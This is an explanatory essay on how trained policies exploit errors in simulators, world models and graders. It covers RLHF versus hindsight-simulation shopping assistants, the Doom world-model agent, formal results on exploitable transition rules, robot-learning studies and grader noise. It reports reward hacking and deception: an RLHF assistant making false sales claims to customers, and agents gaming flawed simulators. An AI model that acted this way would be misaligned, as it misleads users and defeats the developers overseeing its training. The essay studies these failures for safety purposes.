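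The researchers then tested the trained assistants with 200 participants, recruited online and spread over ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained by RLHF and ten used one trained by RLHS. Participants asked questions, received answers generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item. The researchers counted a return as regret.

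| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they saw the outcome, people rated the two assistants about equally. Their first rating of the RLHF assistant had no significant correlation with true utility, so the measure that training had maximised no longer helped to predict it. The RLHF assistant made false claims in 80% of the scenarios, and the RLHS assistant in none.

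The p-values are tiny (4 × 10⁻⁸ for the difference in utility), but they assume independent participants, and people in the same scenario received the same prepared answers. Ten scenarios is also a small sample of what an assistant might say. Still, the difference is large and agrees with the simulations. The RLHS assistant had trained only on simulated customers, so its honesty carried over to real people, at least when they shopped for the same kind of invented products.

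### Can the assistant profit from the simulator's errors?

Liang and colleagues also claim that the benefit survives an inaccurate simulator, even one that is the assistant's own model. Their argument runs like this:

- The evaluator sees a simulated outcome and no longer has to predict one.
- The simulator predicts what follows from the customer's action, without seeing what the assistant said.
- The simulator's error for any given action is therefore the same whatever the assistant said.
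- So the assistant has no incentive to manipulate those errors.

The argument holds for one kind of manipulation, because an assistant's claims can't raise a bad television's score if the simulator never receives them. But the assistant still influences which television the customer buys, and if the simulator overrates one of them, steering the customer towards it earns more reward.

Write p(a|y) for the probability that the customer takes action a after answer y, and e(a) for the simulated utility of that action minus its true utility. The average error in the reward for answer y is

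error(y) = Σ p(a|y) · e(a).

The independence argument shows that e(a) doesn't depend on y. But p(a|y) does, because advice is meant to influence the customer's choice. The error in the reward is the same for every answer only if e(a) is the same for every action the assistant can affect. In that case, the error doesn't affect training, because it adds the same constant to every answer's reward.

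Suppose Option A has a true utility of −1 but a simulated utility of 1.0, and Option B has a true and simulated utility of 0.8. Customers buy the option the assistant recommends 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time.

| Recommendation | Average simulated utility | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | −0.82 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Recommending A gets the higher reward. If the assistant starts by recommending each option half the time and trains with a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, it ends up recommending A 83% of the time, by the formula for the best penalised policy. The average simulated utility rises from 0.90 to 0.95, but the average true utility falls from −0.10 to −0.58.

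The failure in this example doesn't require anyone to lie. The manufacturer might mistakenly list Option A as 8K. The simulator relies on the listing, the assistant repeats it in good faith, and the customer buys a 4K television. The assistant can learn through trial and error that recommending A is rewarded, without knowing about the mistake. This is a small case of model exploitation, in which errors in a model's predictions of an action's consequences make a worse policy look better.

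Hindsight still removes much of the problem, because it limits the assistant to choosing among errors that already exist. With immediate feedback, the assistant can create an error for any product by praising it, and make the error bigger by praising it more. The shopping task has just four actions, so hindsight leaves few errors to choose from, but the risk grows with the number of options. If a simulator's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the largest of four averages about 0.3 and the largest of 10,000 about 1.2. Advice on investments or medical treatment involves far more possible actions than the shopping task.

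To exploit the simulator's errors, the assistant must also be able to predict which options the simulator overrates. If the errors are random across products, nothing in the assistant's prompt predicts them, and they average out over many scenarios. But if the simulator consistently overrates the cheapest television, for example, the assistant can learn to recommend it.

### What the simulator knew about the products

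Whether the experiments test the claim about inaccurate simulators depends on what information the simulator had. Liang and colleagues don't print the simulator's prompt, but they write that the method has no privileged information on real outcomes. However, the assistant's prompt lists the features of every option, and the same product data determine the true utility. A simulator given this list too could look up the outcome of a purchase.

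The results suggest that the simulator did have the list, or something close to it. The script drew the features at random, so without the list the simulator would have had to guess whether an invented television at $1,021 has 8K. Since most invented products don't have a given feature confirmed, training on such guesses would probably have taught the assistant to discourage purchases, which gives a utility near 0. To reach 0.18, the assistant had to steer customers towards suitable products, and it is hard to see how it could have learned that from outcomes unrelated to the real features.

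The run with the assistant's own model as simulator comes closest to a test. Liang and colleagues say this smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately, but they don't give its error rate. Utility was 0.12, against 0.18 with the larger simulator, but the difference could be chance, given the reported uncertainties of 0.041 and 0.025. So RLHS tolerated some inaccuracy. But if the small model had the product list, its errors were probably occasional misreadings scattered across products, which an assistant can't exploit.

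A proper test would use systematic errors. The researchers could mark every television in the lowest price band as 8K in the simulator's list, leave the assistant's list correct, and see whether the assistant starts recommending cheap televisions to people who need 8K. If the argument above is right, it should do so after enough training.

Liang and colleagues expect RLHS to improve as world models do, even when those models are capable but unaligned. Better simulators will overrate fewer options, but better policies will find the remaining overrated ones faster. The experiments didn't test this second effect, because they varied the size of the simulator but kept the assistant small. The argument also assumes that the simulator outputs its actual prediction, which an unaligned simulator might not do.

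### What independence requires

The simulator must not receive the assistant's output. If the simulator is a language model, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt. But a false claim by the assistant can still enter the prompt indirectly, for example in a summary of the customer's reasons, such as "bought A because it has 8K". The shopping task avoids this by reducing the customer's decision to one of four letters.

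That solution works only when the output affects the world through a person's choice. A coding agent's output is itself the action. To predict what a program will do, the simulator has to read it, including any comments and misleading function names. Its prediction therefore can't be independent of what the policy writes, and the policy can write code that the simulator misjudges. For code, at least, developers can often do better than simulation by running the program and observing what happens.

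Training must not link the simulator to the assistant. If they share weights that change during training, an update that raises the assistant's reward can also change the simulator's predictions. This risk was small in the own-model run because the simulator produced its outcomes for a dataset that the researchers collected before training. Systems that train the simulator and policy together lack this protection.

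Even a frozen copy of the assistant shares its mistakes. Suppose the assistant is wrong about 10% of products. A separate simulator that is also wrong about 10%, with errors independent of the assistant's, confirms on average one in ten of the assistant's mistakes and exposes the rest. A copy with the same information confirms all of them. The copy's error for each product still doesn't depend on what the assistant says, so Liang and colleagues' argument still holds, but the simulated outcomes no longer correct the assistant's false beliefs.

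Other parts of the grader can depend on the assistant's words even if the simulator doesn't. In RLHS, the evaluator considers both the conversation and the outcome, so a charming assistant may get some credit even when the user makes a bad purchase. Showing the evaluator only the outcome would prevent this, but then the assistant would get no credit for being clear or polite.

The PPO version has another weak point. Its reward model learns from comparisons made in hindsight, but takes only a prompt and an answer as input. It therefore has to predict from the wording which answers turn out well, which is the kind of judgement that simulation was supposed to replace. A policy could learn to sound like answers that led to good purchases. The results show no sign of this, with PPO and DPO both reaching 0.18, but it might appear in a longer run. Simulating the outcome of every new answer during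 training would avoid the problem but would be slow, since generating the original comparisons alone took more than two days.

Finally, a simulated outcome can only correct errors that show up in it. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, and Option C's listing didn't mention racks. The assistant, trained with partial hindsight, mentioned only Option A and called it the only suitable one. The customer bought it and it did have adjustable racks, so the simulated outcome was accurate and gave the customer no reason to complain. The true utility was 770/950, or 0.81, instead of 1. Oracle hindsight would have revealed the cheaper option, but in most real decisions no one learns how the alternatives would have turned out.

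### Simulated users

The independence argument applies only to the simulator of outcomes. RLHS also simulates the customer, who hears what the assistant says. If the simulated customer reacts differently from a real one, p(a|y) is wrong, and that error depends directly on the assistant's words.

Suppose the assistant praises Option A at length and mentions near the end that it isn't 8K. A language model playing the customer reads the whole reply and buys nothing, so the simulated utility is 0. If 70% of real customers miss the remark and buy A, the true utility is −0.7. Plainly saying that no option has 8K also gets 0 in simulation, so the reward doesn't favour the plain answer. Simulating the televisions accurately wouldn't help, because the error is in predicting what customers notice.

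Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against real people in ten scenarios from the training set, with 30 participants each. It agreed with the majority about which shop was better every time, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But the assistants in those conversations had not yet been trained against the simulated customer, and training favours answers that please such a customer too easily. The later study with 200 people is better evidence because it used trained assistants, and the gains held up.

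The same issue arises for any assistant trained on long conversations with simulated users. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a way to make such users more realistic. It starts from a real conversation and a first representation of the user. Several simulated users, each built on a different language model, act out the conversation from that representation. A judge compares their behaviour with the real user's and notes what they got wrong. A language model then revises the representation, and the cycle repeats.

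The paper calls the judge's comments "hindsight feedback", but this hindsight is about the simulator and comes from comparison with a real record. Using several underlying models also makes the result less likely to fit only one model's habits. However, a recorded conversation shows how the user responded to what one assistant said. A policy in training will produce new replies, and we can't use the record to confirm how the user would respond to those.

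### Robots that train inside learned simulators

In robotics, the simulated outcome is often a video. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first used world models to check or rank a robot's planned actions, and later began to train policies inside them with reinforcement learning. This is attractive because a robot can practise without wearing out hardware or breaking things. Some systems now update the world model and the policy together.

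RLinf's *RL with Wan World Model*, a guide to an open software framework, describes such a system. The policy outputs seven numbers that control a robot arm. Wan, a video generator, starts from recorded frames and produces the camera images that should follow, at 256 × 256 pixels. A learned classifier then assigns the generated images a reward between 0 and 1. Wan and the classifier are both neural networks, and Wan takes the policy's output directly as input. This system lacks the separation that protects RLHS, so a policy may find movements for which Wan generates a convincing but impossible success.

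Hou and colleagues stress that a realistic-looking video is of little use for control if it doesn't follow from the robot's actions, and that the model must also stay consistent over long sequences. The framework's video model receives a description of the task along with the actions. Because that description includes the intended outcome, the model might show the arm completing the task even when the commanded movements would have missed the object. The policy would then be rewarded for a success that came from the prompt.

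## How a policy exploits errors in a world model

Researchers encountered this problem long before video models could simulate robots. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a scene from the shooter game Doom entirely inside a learned copy of the game. Monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

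The researchers first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The policy had only 1,088 weights, which an evolutionary search adjusted to maximise survival inside the world model.

In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Movement can't do either in the real game. The scoring rule only counted time steps, so the error was entirely in the predictions (T̂), not the valuation (û). Ha and Schmidhuber add that the policy received the world model's internal state as input, which made it easier to find movements that disrupted the simulation.

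One remedy for a policy exploiting errors in a world model is to add randomness to the simulated outcomes. The world model outputs a probability distribution over possible next frames, and a temperature setting controls how widely it samples from that distribution.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
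| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game. Adding randomness to the simulated game spoils tricks that depend on an exact sequence of predictions, but adding too much makes the simulation too hard to learn from.

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any policy got a nearly perfect score, so training could not favour better ones, and the resulting policy did no better than random play. The vanishing fireballs are a different failure, because the agent's own movements triggered the error and training reinforced those movements. Only this second failure gets worse as the policy is optimised harder.

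### Why search finds overrated plans

Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a policy can look good in the model but fail in reality because it visits states that are unlike the training data and that the model gets wrong. A small calculation shows why search tends to end up in such states.

Suppose an agent uses a world model to estimate the value of 100 plans and picks the one with the highest estimate. Every plan is really worth 0. For 90 familiar plans, the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten plans lead somewhere unfamiliar, and the standard deviation of their errors is 1. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest estimate averages about 0.25 among the familiar plans and about 1.5 among the unfamiliar ones. The agent picks an unfamiliar plan more than 99% of the time. Even if the unfamiliar plans are really worth −0.5 each, it picks one about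 92% of the time.

The bias in this example comes from choosing the plan with the highest predicted value. The model's errors average zero, and it has no general tendency to overrate unfamiliar plans.

A policy in training tries actions that the world model's data may not cover, even in familiar situations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models Dream of Success* that if the data show only one action in each situation, a model can fit them perfectly without learning what any other action would have led to.

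Errors also build up over time, because a world model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. If every step has a 1% chance of going wrong, and a simulation that has gone wrong stays wrong, 90% of simulations are still right after ten steps, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100. The true figures may be worse, since an early mistake can take the simulation into situations that the training data don't cover.

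### Models that reverse the ranking of two policies

The reversed ranking that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls model exploitation has an exact definition. Write J_T(π) for the average total reward of policy π when outcomes follow the transition rule T, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. Let T be the real rule and T̂ the world model's. For a given reward and a given set of policies, the two rules are *exploitable* if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

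J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T̂(π′) > J_T̂(π).

In reality π is better, but in the model π′ is better.

This follows a definition of reward hacking by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They keep the transition rule fixed and compare two reward functions, R and R̂. The pair is *hackable* if

J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R̂(π′) > J_R̂(π)

for some π and π′ in the set.

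One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the proxy also gives 1 for the bedroom, it is no longer hackable, because whenever it scores one set of rooms above another, the higher-scoring set is at least as good for the owner.

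That result depends on the robot always cleaning the same rooms. If it can also choose rooms at random, the proxy can rank two policies in the wrong order, even with the same house and rewards. For example, cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time is worth 1.5 to the owner but scores only 0.5 on the proxy, while cleaning just the attic is worth 1 and scores 1.

### Why a reversed pair almost always exists

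Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general for rewards, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same for transition rules. If the policy set contains an open subset, any two transition rules rank some pair of its policies in opposite orders, unless the rules are *equivalent* or one of them is *trivial*. Equivalent rules rank all the policies alike, and a trivial rule gives every policy the same value, as the Doom model nearly did at a temperature of 0.10.

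A set of policies contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every other policy with similar enough action probabilities. The set of all policies contains one, and so does the set of all nearly deterministic policies. The set of all policies whose value is within some fixed margin of the best also contains one, so considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem.

The proof compares the gradients of J_T and J_T̂ at each policy. These are the directions of change that raise the real value and the value in the model fastest. If the two directions differ at even one policy in the open subset, some change to that policy raises one value and lowers the other. A small step along that change and a small step the opposite way give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order.

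Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, p and q. Near the current policy, the real value rises by 3 per unit of p and by 1 per unit of q. The model has the correct effect for p but an effect of 1.1 for q. Raising p by 0.01 and lowering q by 0.029 then increases the real value by 0.001 but decreases the value in the model by 0.0019. A more accurate model would shrink these amounts, but some change to p and q would still raise one value and lower the other unless the two gradients pointed in exactly the same direction.

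This leaves the possibility that the gradients point the same way at every policy in the open subset. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities, so gradients aligned throughout a small region must be aligned across the whole policy space. A path of constant real value connects any two policies of equal real value. The value in the model also stays constant along this path, because its gradient has the same direction, so the two policies have equal value in the model. The model's value is therefore an increasing function of the real value, the two rankings are identical, and the rules are equivalent.

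Skalse and colleagues had a simpler proof for rewards because a policy's value is linear in the reward. The value isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so the proof for world models has to be longer, but it also covers rewards.

### From exploitation to hacking, and not back

When a wrong world model reverses the ranking of two policies, a wrong reward can produce the same reversal in the real environment, so every case of exploitation has a matching case of hacking. If π is really better but the model ranks π′ higher, we can construct such a reward by counting how often each policy takes each action in each state of the real environment, giving later steps less weight. The reward for each action in each state is the count for π′ minus the count for π. This favours the actions that π′ takes more often than π, so the reward ranks π′ higher.

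The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each press of a red button and another gives 1 for each press of a blue button. They rank a policy that always presses red and one that always presses blue in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But a mistake about what the buttons do can't change how either reward ranks those policies, because neither reward depends on what happens after a press.

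Developers often compare only a handful of finished policies, and a finite set contains no open subset. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues offer some reassurance here. Given a true reward and a finite set of policies, there is always a proxy that ranks them differently, but not trivially, without reversing any pair. It turns some of the strict preferences into ties. (The later paper found that the proof also needs a minor technical condition on the policies.)

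World models have no such guarantee. The counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the reward at every step, another never earns it, and the third earns it in only one state. They rank in the same order under every transition rule, so every world model ranks them correctly and no policy can exploit it. The counterexample therefore rules out a general guarantee without showing that finite sets are dangerous. Nobody has yet found conditions that separate the safe finite sets from the others, so developers have to check the rankings that matter to them against reality.

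### How far ahead a model can safely plan

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the same paper calls two transition rules *ε-exploitable* only if some policy does better than another by more than ε under one rule and worse by more than ε under the other. It then works out how far ahead an agent can plan without such a reversal.

The answer depends on δ, the model's worst error. For a given state and action, take the largest difference between the probabilities that the two rules give to any set of next states; δ is the maximum of this difference over all states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the rules cannot be ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

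H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

A discount factor of 0.9, for instance, gives an effective horizon of ten steps. For ε = 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, which is 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 33 for δ = 0.001, so making the model ten times as accurate only about triples the safe horizon.

The formula comes from a worst case. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step for as long as it stays in a good state. One action is safe. The other has a 1% chance at each step of dropping the agent into a state where it earns nothing for ever. The world model has the two actions the wrong way round. With a horizon h of 11, always taking the safe action is really worth 11, and always taking the risky one is worth 11/(1 + 10 × 0.01) = 10. The model swaps these values, so the two sides disagree by exactly 1. In general the gap is

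h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ),

and no pair of rules with the same δ can have a larger one. Setting this gap equal to ε and solving for h gives H.

A fixed ε is stricter at longer horizons because the total reward can be larger. If ε is instead a tenth of the highest possible total, the same equation gives 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and 112 for δ = 0.001.

Even so, world models used in practice will rarely meet the condition, because δ is a maximum over every state and action. If a model confidently predicts the wrong outcome in a single situation, δ can be 1, and the safe horizon drops to 1 + ε even if the policy never reaches that situation. Exploitation may still be mild beyond the safe horizon. In two three-state examples with a horizon of ten, the theorem allowed gaps of up to 8.8 and 8.5, but the largest gaps among the policies considered were 0.66 and 4.35. The gap of 0.66 was for the model with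 the larger δ.

### Does training find the reversed pairs?

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, or that much is lost if it does. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Under this definition, a proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty, though no one expects training on dishwashing to produce that policy.

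A developer cares more about whether training leaves the policy worse than it was. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition of reward hacking along these lines in 2024, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it. A proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than a reference policy. If the reference is random play, the Doom agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 was a clear success, because it survived five times as long in the real game, however many reversed pairs its world model contained.

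Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, looked for exploitation in a planning agent and found little. At each step, the agent's policy proposes five sequences of actions. A world model predicts the reward for each sequence, and one step of gradient ascent adjusts the actions to raise that prediction. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again from what it observes. On a task where a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright, the model's predicted returns were close to the agent's actual returns.

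Spieler and Behnke credit the short horizon (15 steps in this version) and the constant replanning, which corrects mistakes before they build up. Weak search probably helped too, since their planner queries the world model 75 times per step, while the sampling planners they compared it with use 120,000 queries. The test covered only one task, with three training runs. When they varied the horizon of another version on three tasks, planning further ahead sometimes made results worse.

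Errors in a world model also do less harm in planning than in training. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a planner uses a prediction to choose the next action, whereas training inside a model passes prediction errors into the policy and its value estimates. A policy that has learned from an error then acts on it in every later situation where the same behaviour applies.

### Simulated and real success in robots

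Several studies from 2026 compare a robot policy's success rate in a world model with its success rate in reality. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a world model on recordings of a robot playing with objects on its own. Several policies then each did 20 trials on the real robot and 50 in the model. The two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.88.

*DreamTrue* (2026) used a physics simulator as the reference and tested 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The baseline world model showed robots completing grasps that failed in the simulator. A policy that truly succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, according to a line fitted to the results, while one that truly succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed about 91% of the time. Training the model further on the outcomes of alternative actions cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage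 points.

These policies hadn't trained in the world models used to assess them, so they hadn't been optimised to exploit the models' errors. The results support using a world model to compare finished policies, but they are weaker evidence for using it to assess a policy that has been trained for thousands of updates to score highly in that same model.

Xu and colleagues tested more directly whether models can distinguish good actions from bad ones. They took successful recordings of a simulated robot arm, altered the actions (for example, by making the gripper let go too early) and ran the altered sequences to see which failed. A released model called Cosmos Policy then predicted how well each would turn out. On one group of tasks, it gave 79% of the 484 failures a value above 0.5. When compared on a random success and a random failure, it gave the success the higher value only 49.7% of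 the time, which is about chance.

On another group of tasks, the same model still could not tell successes from failures, because it gave low scores to nearly all of both. It rated only 2.5% of failures above 0.5, but it also rated 99.7% of successes at or below 0.5.

These results show errors in the model, but they don't show a policy exploiting them. A model that gives good and bad actions about the same value resembles the Doom model at low temperature, and a policy trained in it may learn nothing rather than learn to exploit its errors. Fine-tuning on the altered sequences and their true outcomes raised the share of correctly ordered pairs in the first group from 49.7% to 74.3%, which suggests that much of the original weakness came from a lack of data on failures. However, the fine-tuned model also underrated more of the real successes.

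*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that a robot policy trained in the first version of a world model learned to move in front of a cube instead of grasping it properly, because the model simulated the gripper's position relative to the cube inaccurately. New recordings from the real environment improved the model, and the next policy learned to grasp.

Training in an imperfect model can still be worthwhile. *HaWMPO* (2026) compared several methods that train a world model once, then keep it fixed while the policy learns inside it for 200 steps. The final tests were all in the LIBERO robot simulator.

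| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| No training in the world model | 48.7% |
| WMPO, an earlier method | 56.8% |
| WoVR, adapted to this test | 60.9% |
| HaWMPO, with a penalty on unreliable simulations | 63.7% |

The earlier method gained eight points despite the model's errors. *WoVR* (2026), which introduced one of the other methods in the table, describes those errors as plausible videos that show the robot succeeding when it would really have failed. It also reports gains on physical robots when training limits reliance on such videos. But 200 steps is a short run, and the damage from over-optimisation often appears only later.

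When success in simulation rises and real success doesn't, the cause may be errors in the scoring rather than in the world model. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy to fit a nut, using a vision-language model to score its attempts. The scores rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task. The scorer was counting unfinished attempts as successes, so better predictions of the robot's movements would not have helped.

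### Agents trained on simulated software

Language-model agents that use software face the same problem when another language model simulates the software's responses. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes "hallucination drift", in which the agent explores states missing from the simulator's training data and the simulated responses become less and less like those of any real system. Restricting the simulator's output, for instance to web pages that a browser can display, makes long simulations more stable, but it can't ensure that a valid page is the one the real software would have shown.

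The survey also describes Simia-RL, in which one language model both simulates the environment and computes the reward. Agents trained this way did better on OfficeBench, a test of office tasks, than agents trained in real environments. The survey suggests that this was because the simulated environments gave more consistent feedback and were easier to explore. If so, training in an imperfect simulator can work better than training in a noisy real system, at least before the agent learns to exploit the simulator.

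Little systematic data exists on how accurate these simulators are. *EnvSimBench* (2026) aims to measure their accuracy by comparing simulated responses with those of environments whose code can be run. Good results on such environments may not carry over to software with hidden rules or without runnable code, where developers have the most reason to simulate.

### Precautions with a single world model

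The simplest precaution is to keep simulations short. The agent starts from a state it has observed, simulates a few steps, and uses a learned value function to estimate everything after that. This makes the agent rely more on the value function, which has its own errors. Spieler and Behnke cite earlier work showing that TD-MPC2, a widely used planning agent, overestimates future rewards on complex tasks. In their own runs with a simulated dog, it overestimated them early in training and underestimated them by the end. Short simulations also undermine methods such as RLHS, which rely on the simulation to reveal delayed harm.

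Another approach makes the agent avoid situations where the model is uncertain. Two methods that do this, both from 2020, became standard for learning from a fixed set of recordings. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the model's estimated uncertainty. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, MOReL responds to high uncertainty by sending the simulation into a state that the policy can't leave. MOReL has a proven limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one, though the proof doesn't define the exploitation it guards against.

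In the earlier example with 100 plans, suppose the agent subtracts twice the standard deviation of the model's error from each plan's score. The chance of picking one of the ten bad unfamiliar plans falls from 92% to about 5%. But if one unfamiliar plan had a true value of 1, its chance of beating all the familiar plans would fall from 77% to 15%.

The example assumes that the agent knows how uncertain the model is. In practice, developers usually estimate the uncertainty from how much several networks trained on the same data disagree. If all the networks make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so there is no penalty.

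Spieler and Behnke tested a penalty of this kind on two existing planning agents, TD-MPC2 and its successor BMPC. It was 0.01 times the product of the average predicted value and the spread between several value networks. They added it only at test time, to agents that had trained without it. The average scores on three sets of simulated control tasks were:

| Tasks | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2 with penalty | BMPC | BMPC with penalty |
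|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | 657 | 652 | 711 | 712 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| HumanoidBench | 761 | 166 | 769 | 608 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The large drops on HumanoidBench come from a single task, Reach, where TD-MPC2's score fell from 5,037 to 399. On the other seven HumanoidBench tasks, BMPC's average score rose with the penalty, from 289 to 370.

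The form of the penalty may be part of the reason. The penalty multiplies a value by a spread, so doubling all rewards doubles the predicted return but quadruples the penalty. A fixed weight of 0.01 therefore has a much stronger effect on a task with scores in the thousands. This can't be the full explanation, since Dream-MPC's own planner did about equally well on Reach with the penalty (4,348) and without it (4,239).

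The uncertainty estimates did contain useful information. On the simulated dog, episodes in which the value networks disagreed more had much lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93. Disagreement correlated less strongly with the size of the value error, at 0.46 to 0.68. It may therefore be better for detecting that an agent is doing badly than for identifying which of several similar plans the model overrates.

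The best penalty strength also varies by task. In the *HaWMPO* tests, two of the three task groups did best with a weight of 0.3, and the third did best with a weight of 1. Choosing a weight takes trials in the real environment, or in a simulator trusted as a substitute.

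## Noise and corruption in a grader

In most of the failures described so far, the grader or world model made the same mistake every time the policy revisited it. Graders also make inconsistent mistakes. A judge may pass an answer on one call and fail the same answer on the next.

*Noise* is error that the grader draws afresh at each query, that averages zero and that does not depend on the output. *Corruption* is error that recurs for particular outputs, so that a policy can learn to produce them. Let r̂ₖ(y) be the score from the k-th query about answer y, and r(y) its true reward. Then

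r̂ₖ(y) = r(y) + b(y) + εₖ,

where b(y) is the recurring error and εₖ the noise. If b(y) is the same for every answer, it has no effect on training, like the grader above that added 10 to everything. Corruption is therefore the variation in b(y) from one answer to another.

### Asking the same grader again

We can separate the two by having the grader score the same answer many times and averaging the scores. With m queries, the standard deviation of the noise shrinks from σ to σ/√m, while b(y) stays the same. Suppose an answer deserves 5 out of 10, the grader overrates it by 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A single query usually gives a score between 6 and 8. The average of 100 queries will usually be within about 0.1 of 7, which is still about 2 points too high.

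The spread between calls measures noise but not corruption, because an answer that really deserves 7 would produce the same scores. Finding b(y) requires an outside label. The choice of answers to label also matters, because if the grader overrates 1% of what the starting policy writes, a random sample of 100 of those answers has a 37% chance of including none of the overrated ones.

Setting a judge's temperature to zero makes repeated calls agree, but it doesn't remove the error. Suppose a judge that gives one-word verdicts passes a faulty answer 60% of the time, for an average score of 0.6. At temperature zero, the judge always gives its more probable verdict, so the faulty answer scores 1.

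Noise slows training without changing its direction. In the toy policy with two answers, A scored 1, B scored 0 and each update moved the weight by 0.25 towards A. Noise in the scores with a standard deviation of 2 leaves the average update at 0.25 but gives single updates a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 1,600 samples reduces that to 0.025. If the grader instead overrates B by 1.5 on every call, the average update becomes −0.125, so the policy moves towards the worse answer, and averaging more samples only makes that movement steadier.

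This depends on the update being proportional to the score. Best-of-n instead keeps only the highest-scoring answer, so noise affects which one it returns.

### Two verifiers with the same error rate

A verifier can pass wrong answers or fail correct ones, and its accuracy alone doesn't show how often it makes each error. For example, a verifier that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail might pass 20% of wrong answers and fail 30% of correct ones.

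Suppose a grader awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and it fails 30% of correct answers and passes 20% of wrong ones. If its errors are random on each call, a correct answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap is 0.5, down from 1 with a perfect grader, but correct answers still earn more. In general, the gap is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, so training favours wrong answers only if the rates add up to more than 100%. If the grader instead makes the same errors every time, the same fifth of wrong answers always pass, and each earns as much as a correct answer that passes.

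With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the formula for the best penalised policy gives these shares of correct answers:

| Correct answers before training | After training, fresh errors | After training, recurring errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 78% |
| 5% | 89% | 16% |

Recurring errors do far more damage on hard problems, because most of the answers that pass are wrong. The last column also assumes the policy stays as close as it can to its starting point. A policy that drifts towards whichever passing answer is easiest to write could do worse.

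### Errors that are random only once

A trained reward model's mistakes depend partly on chance. With a different sample of comparisons or different initial weights, it would have overrated different answers. This *estimation error* can average to zero across training runs, but the policy trains against the grader from a single run, where the error is fixed. Repeated queries return the same score, so the policy can exploit the error like any other corruption.

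We can split the recurring error accordingly:

b(y) = c(y) + e(y),

where c(y) is common to all graders built by the same recipe and e(y) changes from one training run to the next. Asking again can't separate these, but training a second grader on new labels can. Suppose the first grader gives an answer 8 and the outside label is 3. If the second grader gives it 4, most of the error was estimation error. If it also gives 8, the cause is probably something the two share, such as a belief common among the raters. Retraining during a run redraws e(y), which is one reason to do it.

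The same mistake can also start as noise and become corruption. A tired rater who picks the wrong answer adds noise to the labels. Once a grader has learned from that label, the mistake affects its scores in the same way at every query.

### The optimizer's curse

Estimation error causes problems even when the estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that when analysts make unbiased estimates of the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate.

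Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that the option with the highest estimate is not underestimated on average. Let i be that option and j the one that is truly best. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, and the true value of i is at most that of j. So the overestimate for i is at least as large as the overestimate for j. The estimate for j is unbiased, so its average overestimate is zero, and the average overestimate for i must be zero or more.

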